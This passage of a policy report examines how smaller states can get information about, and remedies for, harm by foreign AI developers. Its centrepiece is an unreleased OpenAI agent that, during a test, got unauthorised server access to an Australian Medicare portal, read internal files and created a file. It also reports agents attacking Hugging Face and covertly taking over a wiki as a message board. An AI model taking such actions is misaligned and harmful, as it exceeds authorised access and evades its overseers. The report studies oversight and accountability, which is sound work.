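Each side's bargaining power also changes as a project advances. Before approval, the government can refuse and the company can choose another country. Once the data centre is built, the company can't move it, but the country has committed land and electricity and wants the jobs and tax revenue. In Australia, other companies are building the data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to be the main buyers of their computing power, so some of the loss from a failed project would fall on the builders and their lenders.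 The best time for a government to ask for a condition is therefore before approval, and writing it into the permit or the power contract is safer than relying on goodwill afterwards.

A state in the strict case has no such approval to withhold. Kenya could gain one if a company proposed a large enough project there. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion plan for a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya in 2024, but a centre that runs finished models for nearby customers would matter less to a frontier developer than one where it trains them. For now, Kenya's leverage over a developer is mostly its own market and public contracts. It has less AI investment to lose, and no country in Africa or Latin America was on the June list of countries with Mythos. But the United States can respond with tariffs, visa restrictions or aid cuts. Even a small cut in aid may hurt a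 poor country more than the threat of tariffs hurt Canada, so joint action with other countries is valuable mainly as a defence.

### What would show that retaliation deters

Retaliation works best out of public view. If an official drops a draft law after a private warning, there is no dispute to record. Counting how often states gave way in open disputes misses these cases, so it makes governments look more willing to resist than they are.

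Better evidence that US pressure weakens AI rules would be a government removing a duty on developers from a draft law soon after a specific threat, with no election, change of minister or domestic lobbying that explains the removal equally well. Canada's withdrawal of its digital services tax comes close to meeting this standard. Its AI bill doesn't, because it died when parliament was prorogued in January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office.

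Researchers could also compare countries whose voters are similarly worried about AI but whose exports depend on the United States to different degrees. If retaliation deters regulation, the more dependent countries should adopt weaker duties on AI companies, and the difference should grow when Washington makes new threats. To learn whether keeping quiet protects countries, researchers would also need to check whether quiet countries lose access to AI models and face tariffs less often than outspoken ones.

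Kenya's and Nigeria's draft bills could show whether American pressure deters states that have little to bargain with. If their parliaments removed only the duties on AI providers after an American warning, that would be strong evidence of deterrence. If they passed the bills intact and the United States did nothing, it might accept such rules, or it might not expect Kenya and Nigeria to enforce them. Its response to the first serious attempt to fine an American developer would show which.

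## Whether such a country can find out what the models do

A government has to know what a model did before it can ask the developer to fix the model or pay for harm. Australia has a signals intelligence agency, an AI safety institute and a close alliance with the United States. But when an American AI agent entered a government health portal in June 2026, Australia learned of it only because the agent's developer sent an email in September.

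### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had given the agent a question about public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics website that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

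There the agent found that, without an account or password, it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

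The dates below come from the tabled documents, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal. In Australia it is already the early morning of 19 June. |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old test and training runs. |
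| Early September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and doesn't mention it. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate. |
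| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of the breach. |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public. |

Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the parliamentary inquiry's hearing on 6 October that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

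### What each delay depended on

For the first 54 days, OpenAI didn't know about the breach either. It searched its records only after other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it might have searched much later or not at all if nobody had exposed that attack. A duty to report wouldn't have shortened this delay, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't noticed. Australia would have needed OpenAI to watch its agents more closely during tests, but had no authority over how OpenAI ran those tests.

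OpenAI knew about the breach for the next 30 days, while Australia did not. The company said it was "validating and investigating the facts", and Kwon later accepted that it should have given notice with partial information. He also said that Altman didn't know of the breach when he met Marles, although others in the company did. A government that relies on its relationship with a chief executive therefore also relies on what his staff tell him. LBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearing that they could choose whether to notify. A legal deadline would have helped most during this month, because OpenAI already knew about the breach.

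Services Australia took another 12 days to contact OpenAI, and Australia was responsible for that delay. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They then spent several days checking whether the flaw was real. OpenAI could have called a senior official, but Australia could also have given developers a single address that staff monitor around the clock.

OpenAI had already kept quiet about another incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over the site and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI said nothing about it for weeks. According to Reuters reporter Raphael Satter, OpenAI discussed the matter publicly only after Reuters ran a story. It then said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI promised a reporting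 framework on 5 September, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), and said in the same statement that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world. At that point it had known about the Medicare breach for 25 days and had not told Australia.

OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, two months would cost over $30 million, so a small state couldn't repeat the search even if OpenAI handed over the records.

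A company's reassurances are just as hard to check. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. That may well be true, but Australia can't tell how thoroughly the company looked.

### Where else a government can look

A government has several possible sources of information about what the models do besides a voluntary email. They differ in who holds the information and whether a state that doesn't host the AI companies can insist on getting it.

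| Source | Who holds the information | Can a non-host state compel it? | How can it check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports | Developer | Rarely, but it can read what other laws make public | Repeat some tests on the released model |
| Legal information powers | Developer | Yes, if its law reaches the company and the penalty matters | Compare documents with each other and with the model |
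| Contract terms | Supplier | Yes, as a condition of purchase | Test the product before accepting it and after updates |
| The state's own logs | The state | It already has them | Compare them with the developer's account |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluator and developer | Almost nowhere outside the EU | Ask for the methods and repeat a sample |
| Incident reports | Developer | Almost nowhere outside the EU | Compare them with its own logs |
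| Exchange between institutes | Another government | No | Ask a second institute |

Developers usually publish a safety report when they release an important model. Anyone can read it, but it covers only the tests the company chose to publish, and it describes a finished product. The agent in the Medicare portal was an unreleased model. A report published at its release might have mentioned the breach, but too late for Services Australia to fix the vulnerability.

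Legal powers to demand information can reach earlier stages. The EU can demand documents from a developer and fine it for refusing. South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample that has written its own binding duties for providers of general-purpose models. Its Framework Act covers any activity, even activity abroad, that affects Korean users or the Korean market (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*). The science ministry can open investigations and question a foreign company's Korean representative, but it can't send inspectors into an office in San Francisco without American consent.

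Australian cybersecurity agencies want the government to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models in Australia, which they think would bring "access and influence" over leading systems. Local training would make some machines and staff subject to Australian law, but it wouldn't by itself give the government a right to see test results.

Some public bodies already demand evidence when they, or the firms they supervise, buy AI. Schwab and colleagues found several examples:

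- Japan's 2026 procurement guideline makes suppliers to the government complete check sheets on testing. Officials verify the product before release and again after a major update to the model.
- New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance, and whether it shows deception or self-preservation.
- The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells the financial firms it supervises to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

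These terms cover only what the government or a supervised firm buys, and Australia hadn't bought the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. But a purchase contract could also require the supplier to report anything its agents do to the buyer's systems, including during the supplier's own tests. A careful company would find that clause easy to accept.

A state's own logs are the only source it can use without asking anyone else. Web servers can record the requests they receive, so Australia's Medicare portal may have held traces of the OpenAI agent since June. Nobody noticed, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

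Better monitoring might have caught the intrusion. A log can show that someone sent a strange command before dawn, but it usually can't show that the sender was an AI agent, which company ran it or what task it was working on. The developer has that information, and each side can check its records against the other's. For example, OpenAI said that the agent created one small test file, and a complete server log would reveal any others. An agency that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had no logs of the intrusion left to check when OpenAI's email arrived on day 84.

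### Tests by outsiders

Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models by agreement with their developers. It tries to break the models' safeguards and runs human uplift tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Schwab and colleagues point out that the institute has no statutory mandate, that companies choose which models to submit, and that it can't order a change when it finds a problem. So when the US government interrupted its access in September, the institute had no legal right to demand unreleased models.

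Voluntary access still gives a government evidence it wouldn't get from a company's own report. In July, before Australia had heard of the Medicare breach, the institute published its account of agents misbehaving during tests. But a developer that dislikes a result can submit fewer models next time, which gives any institute that relies on voluntary access a reason to be tactful.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work under similar conditions, testing models before release by agreement with the developers. Evaluators report that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to do the work. If they find no problem, that may only mean they ran out of time. METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of a model. Other governments could hire experts in the same way, but experts without access to the model can only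 comment on what the developer has published.

In September 2026 the two leading American developers promised closer access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

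An embedded evaluator who could read OpenAI's security records might have seen the Medicare breach in August, a month before Australia heard of it. The evaluator's terms would determine whether Australia heard any sooner. If the developer chooses the evaluators and keeps their findings confidential, foreign governments gain little. A government with something to offer, such as approval for a data centre, could ask for a right to receive findings that concern its own systems. A company's pledge alone does not give the government that right, and the company can withdraw it.

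### Incident reports and exchange between institutes

Schwab and colleagues divide a duty to report incidents into four parts: an authority to notify, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 provisions they found on reporting serious incidents, 19 state no consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three are EU law, and the other covers generative AI in Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report.

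Which incidents must be reported matters as much as the deadline for reporting them. Many countries handle AI incidents under older rules on data protection, cyber incidents or financial crime, so an AI incident that exposes no personal data and interrupts no service may not have to be reported. The Medicare breach fits that description. It probably also doesn't meet the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm such as death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. A country could therefore copy a typical serious-incident law and still have no right to be told about a case like Australia's.

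A better trigger for reporting such cases would be unauthorised access by an agent, whether or not anyone is harmed. India has moved in this direction with non-binding guidelines that list AI-assisted attacks among the events its cyber agency wants reported within six hours. Australia plans reporting deadlines and some protection from penalties for companies that meet them, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies have less reason to hide an incident if reporting it promptly reduces the punishment. The protection should not cover false or incomplete reports, because a company could then escape scrutiny by filing a brief notice.

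Governments can also learn from each other through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Kenya and Britain. Members have tested openly published models together, and in 2025 they tested two in ten languages, including Swahili. These exercises suit a country like Kenya because anyone can download an open model and run the same test. They provide much less information about closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain gets access to those under agreements with the companies, so it would probably need their consent to share detailed results with Kenya.

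Members also differ in what they can contribute. Australia's AI Safety Institute released its first publication in August 2026, a study commissioned from another organisation (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026). Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. An institute that learns of a dangerous result from a partner may therefore have to persuade another ministry or the developer to respond.

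### How much the twenty jurisdictions require

The August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues shows that few of these sources rest on binding law. The team chose the paper's twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, to cover different regions and levels of influence, and partly by which languages its members could read.

Five researchers searched official texts from 8 June to 30 July. They kept 101 instruments, ranging from laws and bills to guidelines and national strategies, that define general-purpose AI or address its particular risks. They extracted each instrument's provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, and recorded who must comply and what happens if they don't. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence", so that readers can tell a country with no rule from one that nobody had checked. An outside expert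 then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

Overall, 22 per cent of provisions are binding, but only six of the 136 on evaluation are. Ninety of the 136 provide for organisations to test their own systems, and thirty allow an independent third party to do so (some allow both). Most name a type of test without saying what result would count as a failure, so a company could run the required test, get an alarming result and still meet the requirement.

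Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the results to be sent to a named authority, and 65 per cent expressly do not require this. This matters less when a public body does the assessment, as is intended in 46 per cent of the provisions. When a developer does it, the government may know that the assessment exists but be unable to read it.

Practice may be stricter or looser than the texts. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan may get more information than its lack of binding law suggests. The researchers usually made one record for each section of a text, so a long guideline with many sections produces more provisions than a short one with stronger duties. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best. They left out defence and national security,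 where governments may have unpublished agreements with developers.

The team used AI tools, with human checks, for much of the extraction and for translation from some languages. The main pattern became clearer when the team excluded twelve instruments that define only generative AI. But the sample isn't random, so the 22 per cent can't be applied to the rest of the world. A typical country without developers or data centres may have even less law than these twenty.

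### Whether South Korea requires developers to test

The paper seems to contradict itself on South Korea. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But its evaluation section lists two binding provisions that apply to developers: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act.

Article 30 of South Korea's AI act encourages certification for sensitive uses of AI but doesn't order anyone to test a general-purpose model. Its heading begins "Support for verification and certification" in the English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025). The legal publisher Chambers explains that the article allows the minister to help organisations that seek certification voluntarily. Providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain" certification in advance, according to the think tank ECIPE,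 which cites the provision as Article 31. The act defines high-impact AI by its use in fields such as energy, health care and loan decisions (CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025).

Article 32, on safety, comes closer. It sets out the risk duties for operators above a training-compute threshold, whom DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists separately from providers of high-impact AI. A developer could hardly meet those duties without running some tests. But the duty is to assess risk, which Schwab and colleagues count as a separate area, and the act doesn't require a particular evaluation or an outside evaluator.

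South Korea's penalties are also indirect. According to IAPP, a company can be fined for failing to give notice that it is using AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative, or ignoring an order to stop or correct something. A developer that skipped its risk assessment would therefore be fined only if the ministry noticed and issued an order, and the developer ignored it. South Korea thus requires developers to assess their risks, but not to evaluate their models.

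### The least a small state needs

A few skilled people, ordinary paid access to the models and a reliable way to receive warnings are enough for a small state to judge evidence it didn't produce. The staff need to be able to read a test report and notice if it omits which version the evaluators tested, whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model could use, or who chose the tests, but they don't need to build a frontier model. The Medicare agent shows why these details matter, because tests of OpenAI's public models would have revealed little about an internal agent that lacked those models' safeguards.

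Interpreting a developer's test results also takes some statistics. If a developer reports that a model gave no dangerous answers in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, because a model that fails 3 per cent of the time would pass all 100 attempts about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With millions of users, that rate could mean a great many dangerous answers. If the model gave none in 1,000 attempts, the same calculation would put the upper limit at about 0.3 per cent.

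A small team can check some claims itself. If a developer says its model fails 1 per cent of the time, a team in Nairobi could send the public version 300 requests in Swahili, similar to those the developer tested. It should see about three failures if the rate is the same in Swahili. Ten or more would happen by chance only about once in a thousand such trials, so the team would then have good reason to doubt that the developer's figure holds for Swahili. It could take the results to the developer or a larger institute. This would cost little, but it would work only for models the team can access.

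To receive warnings, the state needs a single contact address that staff monitor around the clock, and officials who know whom to call next. It should ask developers to include the time of each intrusion, the network addresses the agent used and the commands it sent, so that government agencies can search their own logs for the same traces. Six months of logs would have more than covered the 84 days of the Medicare case.

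Several states could share most of this work. They could employ one team to read safety reports and write tests in their languages, and keep some questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. They could agree on one form for incident notices and share the technical details with each other, because an agent that enters one health ministry's server through a common flaw may try the same flaw elsewhere. A bloc could also ask a stronger institute for a regular briefing, which is easier for the institute than briefing each member separately.

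Each state would still have to secure its own servers and keep its own logs, since nobody else can search records it has deleted. It would also have to decide for itself how much risk to accept, because a failure rate that is tolerable in Britain may be too high for a country with fewer doctors or a weaker power grid.

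## Whether harm can be put right when the company is abroad

By the end of September 2026 Australia knew that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal, and OpenAI had admitted it. Seven weeks after the prime minister announced the breach, police had not opened an investigation and nobody expected OpenAI to pay a penalty. Evidence leads to a remedy only if a law covers the harm, a court or regulator has power over the company, and the company would lose something by ignoring the decision.

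### What a country can ask for

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main weakness against a foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The company pays the person it harmed | The court may have no way to collect |
| Correction or deletion | The company fixes the product or erases data | Outsiders can rarely confirm that it did so |
| Suspension or blocking | The service stops in that country | Users lose it too, and some get round the block |
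| Fine | The company pays the state | Foreign courts generally won't collect it |
| Criminal liability | The company or its executives face conviction | Prosecutors must prove fault and get hold of the accused |
| Claim between states | One government pays another or promises to act | The other government must agree to have the case heard |

Claims between states are rare, but an old one resembles the AI problem. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in the US state of Washington. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal made Canada pay and imposed controls on the smelter. Australia could seek payment and controls from the United States for damage by an American company's AI agent, but only if the United States agreed to arbitrate. In the 1980s, the United States withdrew its general consent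 to be sued at the International Court of Justice.

### Four obstacles

A court or regulator first has to decide that it has power over the company, and companies often dispute this. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese developer replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Courts in poorer countries can also reject such objections. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled, over Meta's objection, that it could hear a claim against the company about Facebook posts that allegedly fuelled violence in Ethiopia. The claimants want a compensation fund of about $2.4 billion, but so far they have won only the right to continue.

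The claimant then has to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose a patient takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice after a pharmacist failed to warn her. When her lawyer repeats the question, the chatbot may answer correctly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the developer may have updated it since. The developer often holds the only full record of which version answered her and how its safeguards were working.

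Several parties may share responsibility for a harm. One company trains the model, another builds an app on it, a hospital installs the app and a doctor relies on it, and each can blame the others. If the model is open, anyone could have downloaded and altered it, and the victim of an intrusion may not know whose AI agent carried it out.

A claimant who wins still has to collect the money. If the company has no assets in the country, the claimant must ask a court in a place where it does to enforce the judgment. Most American states let their courts enforce a foreign judgment for compensation if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed a fair procedure, but they exclude fines and taxes. A family in Nairobi that wins compensation therefore has a better chance of collecting it in California than the Kenyan government has of collecting a fine.

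Even rich countries struggle to put harm right when the company is abroad. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, €30.5 million in 2024. French, Greek and Italian authorities had already fined it €20 million each, and none has announced that it collected the money. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable.

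### Representatives, insurance, deposits and blocking

Requiring a company to have a local representative achieves little if the representative owns nothing and the penalty is small, as in South Korea. Brazil enforced the same kind of duty more strictly. In August 2024 a supreme court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, blocked the social network X because it had closed its Brazilian office and had no legal representative there. He also had money taken from the Brazilian accounts of X and Starlink, both controlled by Elon Musk, to cover unpaid fines. X appointed a representative, paid what it still owed and was back in early October. Most countries will not be able to collect fines from a sister company's local bank account.

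Shipping law uses insurance to help people get compensation from foreign companies. Under a 1992 treaty on oil pollution, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must be insured, and people whose coast it pollutes can sue the insurer directly in their own courts. A small port state only has to check the ship's insurance certificate before letting it in. A government could similarly require developers to show proof of insurance before selling their models in the country, though insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices.

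A state can require a deposit without involving an insurer. Suppose a developer earns $5 million a year in a small state, and a duty to report breaches would cost it $2 million. If the expected penalty for ignoring the duty is only $1 million, the developer makes more money by ignoring it. Now suppose the state requires a $4 million deposit before sales begin and would keep it in nine out of ten cases where a developer ignores the duty. The expected penalty rises to $3.6 million. After $200,000 in lost interest, the developer is left with $2.8 million if it complies and $1.2 million if it doesn't, so it complies.

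A $4 million deposit would cover little of the damage if a model shut down a hospital network. But a much larger one might drive the developer away, especially if it didn't trust the local courts to return the money.

A country can block a service without going to a foreign court or having any company assets to seize. But blocking doesn't compensate anyone, and it only changes a company's behaviour if the company wants to come back.

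### How the EU treats foreign software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes local companies liable for foreign products and makes harm easier to prove. It covers products that first reach the EU market or enter use there after 8 December 2026. "Product" now includes software, and the directive's preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free open-source software that the developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

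Suppose a woman in Lisbon uses an app that calculates doses of medicine. A Portuguese company built the app on an American developer's model. It recommends ten times the safe dose, and she spends a week in hospital. Her claim would go through four steps:

1. **Damage.** She can claim because she is a private individual with a physical injury. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of personal files. A company can't claim for its own losses.
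2. **Defendant.** She can sue the Portuguese company, and also the American developer if its model was a defective component. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative are liable too. If the buyer can't identify any liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor, which becomes liable itself if it fails to name one within a month.
3. **Evidence.** Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
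4. **Proof.** She must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

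If several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them, and no contract can remove that right. She has three years to sue from when she learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable.

The AI Act already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Under the directive, a representative is anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for a manufacturer. The AI Act representative might therefore also have to pay for injuries, though no court has ruled on this yet. That liability would give anyone taking the job a reason to insist on insurance.

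The defendant would probably argue that scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough to discover the defect. That is a serious defence for a technology whose makers can't fully explain its answers, although member states may remove the defence for some types of product. A developer will find it harder to argue that the defect appeared after the sale, because it remains liable for software and updates under its control.

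The company could also argue that the patient was harmed by bad information and not by a defective product. The directive's preamble says that information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old rules by a newspaper reader who had a skin reaction to grated horseradish. She had followed a printed tip that said to leave it on for hours when it should have said minutes. A dosing app is more like a tool than a newspaper column, but a general chatbot may be somewhere in between.

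The directive would not have helped in the Medicare case even if the portal had been Portuguese, because the victim was a government, the agent apparently destroyed nothing, and OpenAI hadn't released the model. A country without data centres could still copy much of the directive. But if the only company its courts can reach is a small local app maker, that company may go bankrupt paying the victim, or have to sue the developer abroad to recover the money.

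### What other countries have obtained

Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and within weeks won changes to the service, mostly local ones, but its attempt to punish OpenAI achieved less. In December 2024 the data protection authority fined the company €15 million under the GDPR, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

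In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent what Korean users typed to a cloud company linked to ByteDance without their consent. It told DeepSeek to have that data destroyed. DeepSeek had already stopped the transfers. The regulator made the demand under Korean privacy law, and it covered only people in South Korea. The regulator could check DeepSeek's new privacy policy for itself, but not whether every copy of the data on servers in China had been deleted.

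In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia relied on its rules against prohibited content on online services, and Malaysia on its communications law. Malaysia's regulator said X had answered its earlier notices mainly by pointing to its system for users to report abuse. Days after the blocks, X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. That restriction applied worldwide, and X also added location-based blocks on making such images where they are illegal. Malaysia restored access that month, and Indonesia restored it with conditions in February.

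This looks like the widest product change in these cases, but Indonesia and Malaysia weren't the only governments putting pressure on X. Britain's regulator had opened an investigation two days before X's announcement, and California's attorney general opened one on the day of the announcement. In early February, Reuters journalists found that Grok still sometimes produced such pictures.

Canada had no specific law to rely on in its dispute with OpenAI. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police, but the company decided the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and said all options were open. OpenAI then promised looser criteria for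 referring users to the police, a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The new criteria appear to apply beyond Canada. In April Sam Altman apologised to the town, and families of victims sued in California.

The families sued in California, so they don't need an American court to recognise a Canadian judgment. They still have to prove that a call to the police in June would have prevented a shooting eight months later.

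### What followed the Medicare breach

In September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ministers considered referring it to the police, according to ITPro. Head Topics reports that the federal police later told the parliamentary inquiry they had begun no investigation or prosecution because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI isn't expected to face consequences.

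No investigator or court examined whether the agent broke the law, so the police answer doesn't establish that it acted lawfully. A prosecution would still have been difficult, because Australia's offence of unauthorised access requires the accused to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and it covers only data protected by some form of access control. OpenAI says it didn't intend what the agent did, and the agent needed no password. Both difficulties would also apply to an Australian company. The government could have reported the breach to its own police and let them investigate.

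Instead, it plans to change the law. A government review made 18 recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company could commit this offence by failing to take reasonable steps to stop a model it developed from doing harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone at the company intended the intrusion. Ministers have accepted the recommendations, but that only commits them to considering the offence, and they haven't released the full review. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, so a new offence would almost certainly come too late for the Medicare case.

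Australia got some change without a penalty. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. OpenAI says this let it tell New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Monitoring internal tests protects people everywhere. But OpenAI already had a strong reason to improve its monitoring before Australia complained, because its agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July.

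### When punishment discourages reporting

Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI reported it. A company that expects to be fined for what it reports has a reason to keep quiet, and a simple calculation shows how strong that reason can be.

Suppose the fine for a breach is F, the extra fine for hiding it is H, and the chance that the authorities discover a hidden breach is q. Reporting the breach costs the company F, while hiding it has an expected cost of q × (F + H). Reporting is therefore cheaper only if H is greater than F × (1 − q) / q. With a fine of $10 million and a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the extra fine for hiding has to exceed $90 million.

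Limited-use protection stops an authority from penalising a company based on what the company had to report. If the regulator could then prove only 30 per cent of reported breaches from other evidence, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $3 million. An extra fine of just over $20 million would then be enough to make hiding a breach worse for the company than reporting it.

In October, the Australian parliament's AI committee recommended such protection for information that companies volunteer, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says the committee's final report would extend the protection to what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties. The government hasn't committed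 to this, but it has agreed to explore something similar.

An independent investigation would have had little to work with in the Medicare case, because OpenAI's own email connected the intrusion to the company. If a regulator could treat a report as a lead, ask the company for its records and build a case from those, the protection would be weaker and companies would have less reason to be frank. Parliament will have to decide how far regulators may go in following up a report, because the right to investigate independently could otherwise be read as allowing almost nothing or almost anything.

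Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, wants much heavier penalties. More than twenty leaders had called for common AI safeguards and perhaps a new UN institution. In response, according to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, Spielkamp argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thinks governments are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing EU law and the laws against computer intrusion. He expects reckless behaviour would end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

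Personal liability can have quick effects. France arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024. A month later Telegram announced that it would give authorities in any country the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if the authorities made a valid legal request. Durov said that little had changed. France could arrest him because he had flown there. A foreign government cannot detain an executive who stays in California unless the United States agrees to extradite him, and extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

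Existing law isn't always fast, either. Italy took 21 months to move from a block to a fine, and then lost in court. Australia had a law against intrusion, but nobody used it. Spielkamp can fairly reply that these are failures of enforcement, and that a treaty would need enforcing too.

Bigger fines also make hiding more attractive when discovery is unlikely. If the fine is $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed $9 billion, on top of the fine, to make disclosure the less expensive choice. At a 50 per cent chance, a penalty of $1 billion would be enough. Spielkamp's approach therefore suits the EU and the United States, which can demand a developer's records, better than it suits Australia today. A country that depends on companies to confess has more reason to offer limited-use protection, at least until it can inspect for itself.

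Protecting companies that report promptly need not deprive victims of compensation. In aviation, international rules separate accident investigations from decisions about blame so that crews and airlines speak openly. Passengers' families can still claim from the airline, up to a set limit, without proving that it was at fault. Australia could likewise exempt a company from fines over what it promptly reports but still require it to pay for repairs. A public agency that spent money searching its systems after an intrusion could then recover the cost, even if the company's own report was the only evidence.

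### What a small state can do alone

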